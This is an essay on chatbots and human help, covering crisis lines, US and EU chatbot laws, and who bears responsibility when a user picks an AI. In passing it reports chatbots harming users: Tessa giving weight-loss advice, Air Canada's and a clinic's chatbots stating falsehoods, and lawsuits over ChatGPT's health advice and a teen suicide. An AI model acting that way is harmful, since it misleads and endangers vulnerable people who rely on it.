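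*988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, found that the 988 Lifeline received 15% more calls, texts and chats in March 2026 than a year earlier, and nearly 50% more than two years earlier. Yet *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026) reports that fewer than one in five people in crisis use the line. A chatbot could reach some of the others, who may never call a stranger.

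It could also draw people away from a service that seems to save lives. PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents' Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026), from a research centre at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, describes a study of suicides among people aged 15 to 34. After the 988 line launched, there were 4,400 (11%) fewer deaths than projected, and 18% fewer in the states that used the line most. Other things changed in those years too, so this doesn't prove that the line caused the fall. But if the line caused even part of it, a chatbot that kept people from calling could do harm although nothing it said was wrong.

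In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, removed the choice between human and machine help. It closed its helpline, where people with eating disorders could reach staff and volunteers, but kept its chatbot, Tessa, online. NEDA then withdrew Tessa too, after users reported that it had given them advice on losing weight, and had no helpline to send people back to. The case is a strong argument against closing a human service before its replacement has been shown to work, though it provides little evidence about what a current AI system would tell someone with an eating disorder.

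### How chatbots pass people on, and what the law asks of them

General-purpose chatbots mostly refer users in crisis elsewhere, as ChatGPT does with its link to a helpline. The user still has to decide whether to seek that help, and then act on the decision when acting may be hardest.

At least three US states have written this approach into law. New York's law has been in force since November 2025, according to the law firm Orrick's overview, *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has applied since January 2026 to companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol to stop these chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish details of it. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must show a notice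 referring them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) takes effect in January 2027, according to Orrick. It covers a narrower group of AI companions, only those that remember earlier conversations, raise emotional topics unprompted and keep up a personal dialogue. The chatbot must give the user contact details and a link for 988, or for a youth line if the user is under 25. Oregon goes further than California by requiring an additional response if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the referral. The operator must use clinical expertise to decide what that response is.

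| | California | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| What the user must get | A notice that refers him to a crisis service | Contact details and a link for 988 or, if he is under 25, a youth line |
| If he continues to express suicidal thoughts | No separate rule | A further intervention based on clinical best practice |
| What the operator must count | Referrals, in yearly reports to the state from July 2027 | Referrals, in a yearly public report |
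| Must a person join the conversation? | No | No |

Oregon's law requires AI companion apps to provide a link to human care, but users are connected only if they follow it. People sometimes describe the law as doing more. Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (2026), a press release from a crisis-line operator, says in its headline that the law connects teenagers in crisis to human care. The original bill also called for an immediate interruption when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, but legislators dropped this from the final text. Operators can therefore let the chatbot go on talking after the referral.

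The reports that California and Oregon require won't show whether referrals work, because operators have to count only how many referrals they make, not how many users follow them or reach a counsellor. A company whose chatbot shows the notice 100,000 times may have helped many people or taught them to ignore it.

Both laws, like a similar one in Washington State, also exempt chatbots that businesses use only for customer service, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank. So if a man tells his card company's chatbot that he can't pay his debts and doesn't want to live, these laws don't require it to mention a helpline. Few customers will write this, but some people who contact a lender about a debt are desperate, and the lender's chatbot may be the only one they talk to that day.

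### Three policies for a suspected crisis

A service that detects a possible crisis can do more than show a link. It can ask neutrally whether the user wants a person or the AI, start connecting them to a person by default and let them decline, or keep the AI talking to them while it finds a person. The best option depends on how often the service is wrong about a crisis and how much harm each kind of error does.

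Most suspicions that a user is in danger will be wrong, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a support chatbot holds 10,000 conversations, and the user is in danger in 50 of them. The detection system flags 40 of those 50, along with 2% of the other 9,950, which is 199 false alarms. Only 40 of the 239 flagged conversations, about one in six, involve a user in danger, even though the system classifies about 98% of all conversations correctly.

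Suppose that half of the flagged users in danger would choose a person if the service asked neutrally, and that three quarters would accept one if the service connected them by default. Among users flagged by mistake, 10% would choose a person and 25% would accept one. These numbers are invented too, but it is plausible that more users would accept a person by default than would choose one, since people tend to stay with a default.

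| | Ask neutrally | Connect by default |
|---|---|---|
| People in danger who reach a counsellor | 20 | 30 |
| People in danger whom the service flags but who don't reach a counsellor | 20 | 10 |
| People in danger whom the service never flags | 10 | 10 |
| False alarms that reach a counsellor | 20 | 50 |

Connecting by default gets ten more people in danger to a counsellor, but it also leads to 30 unnecessary conversations. If each of those lasts 15 minutes, together they take seven and a half hours of counsellors' time. That seems worthwhile for a service with enough staff. On a line that already leaves some chats unanswered, those conversations take counsellors away from other people in crisis, and connecting by default could be the worse choice.

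The choice of policy makes no difference to the 10 people the system never flags, because all three policies start only when the system suspects distress. For these people, it matters whether the service offers a working route to a person throughout the conversation. The best argument for an opening choice in a support service is that it doesn't depend on detection, so a user who hides his distress from the software can still press the button for a person.

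| Policy | What a missed or refused case costs | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask neutrally | The user carries on with the AI or closes the window, perhaps because he couldn't face deciding | An odd or slightly insulting question |
| Connect by default, with a right to decline | An unflagged user gets no offer, and a flagged one who fears human intervention may leave at once | A stranger the user didn't ask for, a counsellor's time and perhaps less candour with the chatbot in future |
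| Keep the AI talking while finding a person | An unflagged user stays with an AI that treats the conversation as ordinary, and a flagged one depends on the AI until someone arrives | A search for a person, which the service can call off if the AI clears up the misunderstanding |

Unlike the other policies, keeping the AI talking can reveal a false alarm before a counsellor spends any time on it. If the user wrote that a deadline was killing him, one more question may settle the matter. The AI also fills the minutes of silence in which people give up on a text or chat line. The risk is that the user has only the AI to rely on at the most dangerous moment. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* warned in March 2026 that such systems might not yet respond properly to a suicidal crisis, despite their safeguards. Models have improved since then, but a service should test its own with clinicians before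 relying on it. The service must also have a person available to take over. If nobody comes, the user has waited for help that the service couldn't give, and may conclude that no one else will come either.

A service can combine the last two policies, since one determines who takes over and the other what happens in the meantime. When the danger seems immediate, that combination is probably better than a neutral question. The AI tells the user that it is connecting him to a person, explains why and how long it should take, and stays with him until then. He doesn't have to compare options, but he can say no. This gives him the clear recommendation and explanation that helped in Botti and colleagues' experiments, without assuming that he wants to give up control. When someone is sad or lonely but doesn't seem to be in danger, asking is the better policy, because false alarms are more common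 and an error does less harm.

The right to decline means little if declining ends the conversation. Someone who refuses a counsellor because he fears the police should be able to keep talking to the AI, with the helpline's number visible and the offer still open. He should also be told before he chooses whether the counsellor can send the emergency services without his agreement. If the service hides this to get more people to accept, he may accept once but not trust it the next time he needs help.

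## What do laws and proposed laws require?

A law can give chatbot users the right to know that the chatbot is a machine, or the right to reach a person if they ask. It could also require companies to offer the choice of a person before help begins. The main laws in the European Union and California give users the right to know and give some customers the right to ask for a person, but none requires companies to offer the choice at the start.

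| Law | To know the helper is a machine | To reach a person on request | To be offered a person at the start | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, unless it is obvious | No | No | Since 2 August 2026 for this rule |
| EU Directive 2023/2673 | No | Yes, for financial services sold at a distance | No | Since 19 June 2026 |
| California's 2018 law on bots | Only where someone means to deceive | No | No | Yes |
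| California's AB 1609 | Yes, if people are likely to be misled | Yes, from large businesses | No | From 1 January 2027 |

The state laws on suicidal users, which require only a referral, are a separate matter.

### The right to know

The AI Act has the broadest rule on disclosure. A company that supplies an AI system meant to talk directly with people must design it to tell them, no later than the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The company can omit this only if it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. A window labelled "Chat with AI" meets the requirement. The rule matters more on the telephone, where people can mistake a chatbot for an employee. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, some customers were told late or never that the caller was a chatbot. A company that made such calls to customers in the EU today would be breaking the law. The rule doesn't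 give anyone the right to speak to a person.

California's older law, from 2018, is narrower. It bans using a bot online to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, according to *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators. The ban applies only when there is intent to mislead, so it may not cover a company that says nothing and lets customers make their own assumptions. In 2025, another bill, AB 410, would have required bots to identify themselves before every interaction and answer truthfully when asked what they were, but it stalled in a Senate committee.

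Under AB 1609, the company's intentions no longer matter. A large business can't present a customer service chatbot as a human, and it must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to think it is human. An early draft also required companies to keep the disclosure accessible throughout the conversation and to repeat it on voice calls when the customer asked, but legislators removed those requirements in April 2026.

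### What AB 1609 gives a customer

AB 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 28 September 2026, is mainly about reaching a person. As enacted, it covers only businesses with revenue of more than $500 million a year, customers whose account address is in California, and goods and services that people pay for. It excludes services that have a free version with an optional upgrade, as many apps do. The law could apply to the woman with the disputed charge if she lives in California, pays a yearly fee for her card, and has a card company with that much revenue.

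The law requires a company to give customers a simple way to ask for a person during business hours, on every channel where it provides customer service. When a customer asks, the company must make a good-faith effort either to connect them to an employee within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment within one business day. The company can choose which to provide. Once the customer has reached an employee, the company must also try not to keep them waiting for more than 15 minutes at a time or more than an hour in total.

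The law's duties apply only during the hours when the company normally provides customer service, so a customer who asked for a person at eleven at night would not be covered until the morning. The definition of these hours mentions ten hours a day over a five-day week or eight hours a day over seven days, and it excludes public holidays.

The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. Pharmacies can comply by returning a phone call within one business hour. Companies don't have to open new channels, and a company without telephone service on 1 January 2027 doesn't have to add it, as long as customers can promptly reach an employee some other way.

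For the woman with the disputed charge, the law's biggest gap is that the person she reaches doesn't need any authority to resolve the dispute. The law defines a customer service agent as a natural person, including a contractor, who provides customer service or support for the business. Someone who can only repeat the company's policy on disputes would meet this definition. The business must try to connect her to such a person, which doesn't guarantee her a human option.

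The bill doesn't guarantee a choice at the start of the conversation either. A large company complies if customers can ask for an employee through "commonly understood commands, prompts, menu selections, or verbal requests" during the interaction, so customers won't have to learn a different command for each company. A chatbot can still greet customers and ask about their problem without mentioning employees, as long as it responds as required when someone asks for one. In late June the bill still required the request feature to be "clear and conspicuous", but legislators cut those words before the final vote.

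### Good faith, penalties and exemptions

The good-faith standard weakens the time limits. A company meets it by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" intended to achieve compliance. Showing that a customer waited 40 minutes therefore does not by itself prove a violation, because the company can reply that it planned its staffing sensibly and had an unusually busy morning. But the standard applies only to waiting times, so good faith doesn't excuse a company that gives customers no way to ask for a person.

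Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers can't sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for the first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. For a company with revenue of $500 million, $10,000 is 0.002% of a year's revenue. The law doesn't define a single violation, so the courts may have to. If each customer counts as a separate violation, 1,000 customers would cost the company up to $9,995,000, or about 2% of its revenue.

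The exemptions cover several places where people have good reason to want a person:

- Hospitals are exempt for almost everything patients contact them about, including appointments, billing and insurance.
- Credit reporting agencies are exempt.
- Telephone and water companies are exempt for services that already comply with the state utility regulator's own service rules.
- Channels meant only for employees or for dealings between businesses are exempt.

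The law also excuses companies during emergencies, computer outages and other events beyond their control. It covers only private businesses, so it doesn't apply to calls to government offices such as the Social Security Administration.

### How five minutes became fifteen

Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced the bill in January 2026. The announcement, Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur's *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces Right to Human Customer Service Act* (2026), promised access to a person "within a reasonable amount of time". The outline that Zbur submitted that month set the limit at five minutes. The bill's successive drafts show how legislators loosened that limit and much else:

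| | March draft | April draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| How strict the limit is | The company must meet it | Good-faith effort | Good-faith effort |
| Total time on hold | 10 minutes | One hour | One hour |
| Hours | 8 am to 6 pm every day | The company's normal ten-hour day | The company's customer service hours |
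| Estimate of the wait | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Who chooses between a person now and an appointment | No appointments | The customer | The company |
| Telephone line | Online companies must offer one | Companies that have one must publish the number | Companies that have one must publish the number |
| Process for complaints about not reaching a person | Required | Not required | Not required |

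The April draft would have given customers more control than the enacted law does. It let them choose between text, email and telephone, and between an immediate connection and a later appointment. By 10 June, the draft let the company decide whether to offer an appointment. If it did, it had to offer one within an hour of the request or within an hour of the start of the next business day, unless the customer preferred another day. By 25 June, the deadline was one business day.

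The 10 June draft still included the duty to estimate the wait, but it had been removed by 25 June. The removal hurts customers who have to decide whether to try the chatbot first. It may also hurt companies, since Kagan and colleagues found that showing people the times could persuade more of them to choose the chatbot.

Appointments let companies spread a morning's requests over a quieter afternoon. They suit customers who can take a call at work but are nearly useless to those who can't. If such a customer misses the appointment, she has a legal right to ask for another, but not to get a better one.

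### What supporters and opponents argued

The Communications Workers of America, a trade union whose members include call-centre staff, sponsored the bill. A coalition of unions argued that companies replace qualified employees with chatbots, and that customers then lose hours of work time over simple problems. The coalition's most serious example was someone who can't reach a pharmacist. The union also feared for its members' jobs. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection discussed that concern in its April analysis, noting that customer service jobs often pay well and don't need a college degree.

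The two aims overlap, but a company could comply with AB 1609 by employing contractors abroad, which would help customers in California but not call-centre workers there. At the end of June, the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed ten supporters of the bill. Nine were labour organisations, and the other was TechEquity Action, which campaigns on technology and inequality.

The committee's analysis was hardly neutral. It opened by stating that chatbots are increasingly common and "everybody hates them", which isn't true of the job applicants who mostly chose an AI interviewer or the patients in South Yorkshire who preferred Emma. The analysis quotes a company's survey in which 81% of 594 consumers would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. But only 28% of that group said they would wait more than five minutes. If those answers are a guide,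 the five-minute limit was close to the longest wait customers would tolerate, and many who want a person will give up within 15 minutes.

Business groups opposed the bill even after legislators weakened it. In June, CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter from a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, still called the requirements "significantly onerous" and warned of higher prices and poorer service. An earlier letter from the coalition also raised security concerns, saying that customers may have to upload documents to prove their identity, which they can't do over the phone, and that companies often record calls in which people read out sensitive details.

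That objection was reasonable for the March draft, which would have forced online companies to open a telephone line. It is much weaker against the enacted law, which lets them have an employee answer in the chat window.

Internet Works, an association of online companies, made similar complaints about the June version. It objected that a free app would face the same rules as a paid subscription, although the bill's definition of services already left out free ones. It also argued that companies would drop useful chatbots to avoid having to offer human help, but they would gain little by doing so under the final text, which applies to large businesses whether or not they use a chatbot. A stronger point was that deadlines rush staff. The law measures how soon an employee answers but not whether the problem gets solved.

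In August, the Business Software Alliance's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026) opposed the bill on the narrower ground that it could apply to services businesses sell to one another, though it recognised that this wasn't the bill's purpose. The enacted exemption for business channels is broader than the June version's, which didn't cover businesses contacting a company as its customers.

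The most useful criticism came from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank. Its *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) was written in March about the version of the bill with a five-minute limit. One of its two objections was that demand for customer service rises and falls, so a fixed limit would force companies to employ enough people for the busiest hours. The appointments and good-faith standard added since then largely meet that objection.

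The other was that nobody would have reliable figures on waiting times. The bill didn't require companies to record them, so the state would have had to prove repeated violations from customers' complaints alone. This problem has become worse, because the January outline called for companies to track their own compliance and the March draft required a complaints process, but the enacted law requires neither. Prosecutors no longer have to prove a pattern of violations, but they still have to find out how long people waited and overcome the defence of good faith.

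The Reason Foundation proposed a legal standard based instead on whether customers get their problems resolved, by a human or a machine. This would measure what customers mostly want, and it wouldn't penalise a company whose chatbot works. But someone has to decide when a problem is resolved. The bank customer who complained to the CFPB was told twice that a dispute would be opened, and a company's records might well have counted each of those chats as a success. A right to ask for a person lets the customer decide whether the chatbot has failed. It also protects people who would rather not use a machine at all, whom a resolution standard wouldn't help.

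### The European right to a person in financial services

EU countries have had to apply Directive 2023/2673 since 19 June 2026. It covers financial services sold at a distance, such as a loan or an insurance policy bought online. If the seller uses online tools, such as a chatbot or automated advice, the customer can request and obtain human intervention before the contract is concluded and, in justified cases, afterwards. The help must be in the same language as the information the seller provided before the contract.

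The right is therefore strongest when a customer is deciding whether to buy. It would help someone who doesn't understand a loan offer more than it would help the woman with the disputed charge, who already has her card. In the EU, her right to human help would depend on whether a disputed charge counted as a justified case.

News reports can make the right to human help sound broader than it is. In July 2026, Wilson reported for the Irish radio station Newstalk that shoppers would soon be able to ask for human help (*EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*). EU law at the time gave no such right to someone buying a coat, for example. If the story was about the financial services directive, as its date suggests, the headline was much too broad.

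Other EU rules partly cover other purchases. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a contact point that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. The *Digital Fairness Act Series* on Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that a chatbot can't be a company's only contact channel under EU law. But a second channel may not lead to a person, because a phone number can connect a customer to another machine.

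In October 2024, the European Commission published its Fitness Check, a review of consumer law. According to Inside Privacy, the review identified the lack of a right to demand human contact across all kinds of business as a gap in consumer protection. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) reports that the Commission's public consultation the following year included the use of chatbots for customer service among the problems with digital contracts.

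### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November 2026, is a proposed regulation on unfair commercial practices, with new rules on manipulative design, influencers, personalised advertising and fairness in contracts. Elisabeth Grossmann, an Austrian member of the European Parliament, welcomed the proposal the same day for including a right to a human contact person. In a press release, APA-OTS's *SPÖ-Grossmann* (2026), she describes passengers who try to claim compensation for a cancelled flight, get caught in an endless chatbot loop and give up on money they are owed. She argues that a chatbot must not become the doorkeeper of consumer rights. Bergt (2026) also promises "more human service" in the headline of *EU-Kommission stellt Digitalgesetz vor*, a report in the German newspaper taz.

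Grossmann's description suggests that the proposal would fill the gap the Fitness Check found. But she supports the proposal, and a right to a contact person can mean very different things. AB 1609 shows which details matter. A customer with a cancelled flight needs to know how soon the person must answer, whether an appointment the next day is enough, and whether that person can approve the compensation or only send her back to an online form.

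The Commission also proposed a companion directive that amends existing consumer law. Its stated purpose is to simplify the rules and reduce businesses' administrative burden while maintaining consumer protection. Grossmann attributes the right to a contact person to the Digital Fairness Act, not to this directive.

A regulation applies directly, whereas a directive takes effect through 27 sets of national law. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the choice of a regulation would allow the Commission itself to investigate certain infringements that affect people across the EU and to fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. For a company with turnover of $500 million, that is $30 million, or 3,000 times AB 1609's highest penalty for a single violation. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because 6% is a ceiling for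 widespread infringements and California can add up penalties for many separate violations.

The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and member state governments still have to take positions on it, and either can change it. Those changes could narrow the right to human help, as happened in California between March and June. The new rules would apply 12 months after they enter into force, so customers are unlikely to be able to use them before 2028.

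### Narrower laws and a federal bill

Some laws establish a right to reach a person in particular industries or countries. California's AB 578, passed in 2025, requires food delivery apps to let customers reach a person when the automated system can't deal with their problem. The apps can still make customers try a chatbot first, whereas AB 1609 lets customers ask for a person without doing so. The difference may be a few minutes for someone reporting a missing pizza, but it could decide whether a customer who can't make herself understood by the chatbot gets any help.

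Spain adopted a general law on customer service in December 2025, without waiting for the EU to legislate. The law prevents large companies from relying only on automated replies and gives their customers a right to personal attention. A strong European right would make the most difference in countries without such a law.

In the United States, federal efforts had not succeeded by June 2026, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. Joe Biden complained as president about customer service "doom loops", and in 2025 two senators introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act. According to the analysis, the bill would require call-centre agents to disclose immediately where they are or that they are an AI, and then to transfer customers to a call centre in the United States on request. The bill aims to protect American jobs as well as customers, so someone talking to a helpful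 employee in Manila could also ask for a transfer.

The bill comes close to offering a choice at the start, because customers would learn at once that they were talking to an AI and could ask for a person before explaining their problem. But customers who don't know they have a right to a transfer would benefit little from it. If the AI also had to mention the transfer in its opening words, they would have an explicit offer of a person before help began.

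## Does the user's choice move responsibility away from the provider?

A company that lets people choose between a person and an AI system could later argue that anyone who picked the AI accepted its mistakes. Whether that is fair depends on how the company offered the choice and which responsibility it wants to shift to the user.

Suppose a man comes home from a long flight with a sore, swollen calf and opens his health insurer's advice chat. One button offers an AI assistant now, and the other offers a nurse in two hours. He presses the AI button, which takes him out of the queue for the nurse. The chatbot tells him that he has probably strained a muscle and should rest. In fact he has a blood clot. The next day part of it reaches his lungs, and he survives but spends a week in hospital.

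The case is invented, but a pending lawsuit resembles it. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that dangerous and inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive clot in his lungs.

### Three kinds of responsibility

The man is responsible for choosing the AI. Nobody forced him to, and only he can say why he didn't wait for the nurse. But the insurer had some part in that decision, because it wrote the button labels and decided how many nurses to employ, which largely determined the wait.

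The insurer is responsible for the quality of the help because it picked the AI system, decided which questions the system could answer, and could test it before any patient used it. The man could do none of this, and choosing the AI gave him no more control over its advice than choosing the nurse would have given him over her training.

The remaining question is responsibility for the harm, meaning who should bear the cost of the week in hospital and whether the man has a fair complaint. Who made the choice doesn't automatically settle this. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon makes a similar point about money in *The Significance of Choice* (1986). Someone from a fortunate family who works hard and gets rich can take pride in the effort, because it was his own. But that effort may not justify his having more than someone whose bad start in life left her unable to make the same effort.

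### Giving up the complaint

On one account of why choices matter, a person who knowingly passes up a better outcome can't complain about not getting it. Scanlon calls this the Forfeiture View and rejects it. Lawyers know the idea by the Latin maxim *volenti non fit iniuria*, which means roughly that nobody wrongs a person who consents.

Scanlon explains its appeal with an example. Town officials have to dig up and move hazardous waste, which will release some dangerous chemicals. They fence off the site, put up signs and broadcast warnings. One man never hears the warnings and goes for his usual walk. A woman hears them, gets curious, sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence. Both suffer lung damage, but she, unlike him, seems to have given up her right to complain. Someone who weighed the risk carefully and decided to work outdoors that day would have given up the same right, so her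 foolishness isn't the reason.

The man with the swollen calf knew that he was choosing a machine and that he could have waited for a nurse. On the Forfeiture View, he can't complain that the machine was impersonal or that it couldn't examine his leg. He can still complain about the dangerous advice unless he also knew that he was risking it. If the screen warned him that the AI could miss a serious illness, a defender of this view would say he gave up that complaint too.

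The main weakness of the view is that it focuses on the user's decision and mostly ignores how the provider arranged the options. If the insurer dismisses half its nurses and the wait grows to four hours, more patients will press the AI button. They all do so knowingly, so on this view more of them give up their complaints, and the insurer reduces its responsibility by making its human help worse. A defender could reply that a bad enough alternative makes the choice involuntary, but that concedes that the conditions of the choice matter too.

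The Forfeiture View also has an odd result when a service has a default. Olsaretti (2013), in *Scanlon on Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, writes that this view lets us make people bear certain burdens if and only if they actively chose them. On some websites, a visitor who ignores both buttons and starts typing gets the AI. Under this view, that visitor can still complain about bad advice because they didn't actively choose the AI, but a visitor who pressed "Chat with AI" can't, even though both saw the same screen and got the same advice.

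### Whether the provider did enough

Scanlon's *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013) starts instead from three reasons people have for wanting a choice. Diners want to order their own food because they usually know what they will like. People want to pick a present for someone they love because it means more if they chose it themselves. Adults want to make the decisions that other adults make because having someone else decide suggests that they aren't competent.

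The value of a choice depends on the conditions under which it is made. Scanlon can't read Chinese, so if the menu is in Chinese, he may get a better meal when someone else orders. The man with the swollen calf is partly in that position. He knows how long he is willing to wait and how he feels about talking to a machine, but he can't tell how often the chatbot mistakes a clot for a strain.

Sometimes a choice is useful only as protection. Nobody in Scanlon's town wants the option of breathing in chemicals. The warnings are valuable because they make injuries less likely, as do the fence and the covered trucks. Scanlon thinks the woman who climbed the fence has no complaint because the officials had already done as much to protect her as she could reasonably ask. If they had put up signs but no fence, that might not have been enough.

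The insurer's two buttons are like the signs, so its responsibility depends on what else it did. It could have tested the chatbot on dangerous symptoms, had it ask about recent travel, and made it send anyone with one swollen calf for an urgent examination. These measures are a small burden compared with the harm of a clot in the lungs. If the insurer didn't take them, the man's complaint stands, however freely he chose. The insurer would have a good defence if it had taken them and he had ignored clear advice to get the leg examined that night.

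Scanlon also argues that having a choice is usually what matters, whether or not one consciously makes it. For example, a gym that is closing tells a member to collect his shoes by 1 April or it will give them to charity. He means to go but forgets. Although he never decided to give up his shoes, he can't complain when they are gone.

Scanlon treats waivers in much the same way. A climber who signs a form without reading it may lose his right to complain about an injury if he should have understood what he was signing. But the form in Scanlon's example doesn't cover injuries caused by the gym's negligence. And someone who clicks "Agree" to install a software update isn't bound by a term giving Bill Gates half his income, because he couldn't reasonably have expected it. A patient who presses "Chat with AI" should expect to talk to a program, but he has no reason to think that he is also excusing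 the insurer from testing it.

The most serious objection for a service like this concerns users who choose differently from most people. Voorhoeve, in *Scanlon on substantive responsibility*, points out that Scanlon judges a set of options by whether it generally leads people to avoid the harm. By that test, if nine in ten patients with a swollen leg wait for the nurse, the buttons seem to protect people well, and the tenth patient, who can never bring himself to bother a nurse, seems to have no complaint.

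Voorhoeve would instead ask what outcomes this person could reach, and how well placed he was, given how he tends to choose, to reach the good ones and avoid the bad. This would protect the reluctant patient better but is hard to apply, because a service seldom knows a new user's habits. Scanlon relies on typical people partly because general rules have to work without such knowledge. Still, an insurer can know that some of its patients avoid bothering nurses, even if it can't tell which ones, and can design the chatbot's questions with them in mind.

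### Four conditions for moving some of the responsibility

The two accounts agree on more than their examples suggest, since both require the user to have a real alternative and relevant information. A user can't knowingly pass up a nurse who isn't available, and a provider hasn't done enough if the only alternative it offers is useless. Without relevant information, the user neither accepts the risk nor has much chance of avoiding it.

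The user also needs the capacity to decide, which severe distress can take away. Finally, he needs a way to change his mind. The Forfeiture View doesn't obviously require this, but Scanlon's does, because he thinks it reasonable to want some protection from one's own mistakes. It is especially important when the choice comes at the start of a conversation, because the user has to pick a helper before finding out how good the help is.

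| Condition | The man with the swollen calf | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A real alternative | A nurse in two hours would have been soon enough to send him to hospital, but the wait made her look like a poor use of his evening | Partly |
| Relevant information | He saw how long each helper would take, but not which symptoms needed a nurse or how reliable the AI was | No |
| The capacity to decide | He was tired and sore but thinking clearly | Yes |
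| A way to change his mind | He had lost his place in the queue, and the confident answer gave him no reason to go back | No |

The man is therefore responsible for choosing the AI, but very little responsibility for the harm moves to him. Much more would move to him if the screen said that anyone with new swelling in one leg should speak to a nurse, and if the insurer held his place in the queue while he used the chatbot.

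Even when a service meets all four conditions, only some of the responsibility moves to the user. Someone who asks a chatbot about a late parcel, knowing it may not be able to help, can hardly complain about losing five minutes if it can't, but he can complain if it tells him the parcel has arrived when it hasn't. The provider remains responsible for the accuracy of the answers because none of the conditions gives users control over it.

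Whether human help after a wait is a real alternative also depends on the person. A customer with a late parcel can tolerate two hours. The same wait may be useless to someone who is thinking of killing himself tonight, and a service that offers him a machine now or a counsellor in two hours can't say that he turned down a counsellor.

### Courts and the company's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but it linked to a page that said they couldn't apply after travelling. Moffatt booked two flights and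 applied within that period, but the airline refused the refund. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customers a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

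On the day of the death, Moffatt also spoke by telephone with an Air Canada employee, who estimated the reduced fare. There was no evidence that the employee had explained whether passengers could apply for it later, and the tribunal still found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot. A customer who can reach an employee doesn't necessarily have to confirm the chatbot's answers with one.

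The ruling doesn't settle whether a company can protect itself through its terms and conditions. Air Canada said that its terms barred the claim but never gave the tribunal the relevant part of them, so the defence failed for lack of proof.

The man with the swollen calf could make a similar argument. His choice might even help him, because an insurer that presents an AI as one of two ways to get medical advice invites people to rely on it. But if the insurer clearly warned him beside the button that the AI can't rule out a serious illness, he would have a harder time showing that he relied on the AI reasonably.

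A German appeal court has also refused to treat a chatbot as a third party. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the decision of 12 May 2026, in which the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a company that runs a cosmetic medicine practice. The chatbot on Aesthetify's website had told people that the two doctors who manage the company were specialists in aesthetic medicine or plastic surgery. The claim appeared nowhere else on the website, according to the judgment, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has put online.

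The association had sued to stop the false statements, and no patient was claiming compensation. The ruling wasn't final in June, and the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

Other German courts have reached similar conclusions under different laws. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes a pattern of rulings from Munich, Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that attribute an AI system's statements to the company operating it. However, Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* reports that a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI-generated search results days after the Munich ruling against a search engine operator.

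These rulings make it hard for a company to blame its chatbot, but it could still try to blame the user. According to DLA Piper, a 2025 California law called AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but still lets them present evidence of comparative fault. Under comparative fault, a court reduces the compensation by the injured person's share of the blame. If the man's losses came to $100,000 and a jury found him 20% at fault for not waiting for the nurse, the insurer would owe him $80,000. The insurer could cite his choice at the start of the conversation as evidence of that fault.

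### When the company blames the user

Adam Raine, who was 16, killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months, and his family sued OpenAI. Lawler (2025), in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*, reports that the company responded in court by attributing the harm to Raine's "misuse" and "unauthorized use". It cited its terms of use, which prohibit teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and prohibit anyone from using it for suicide or self-harm.

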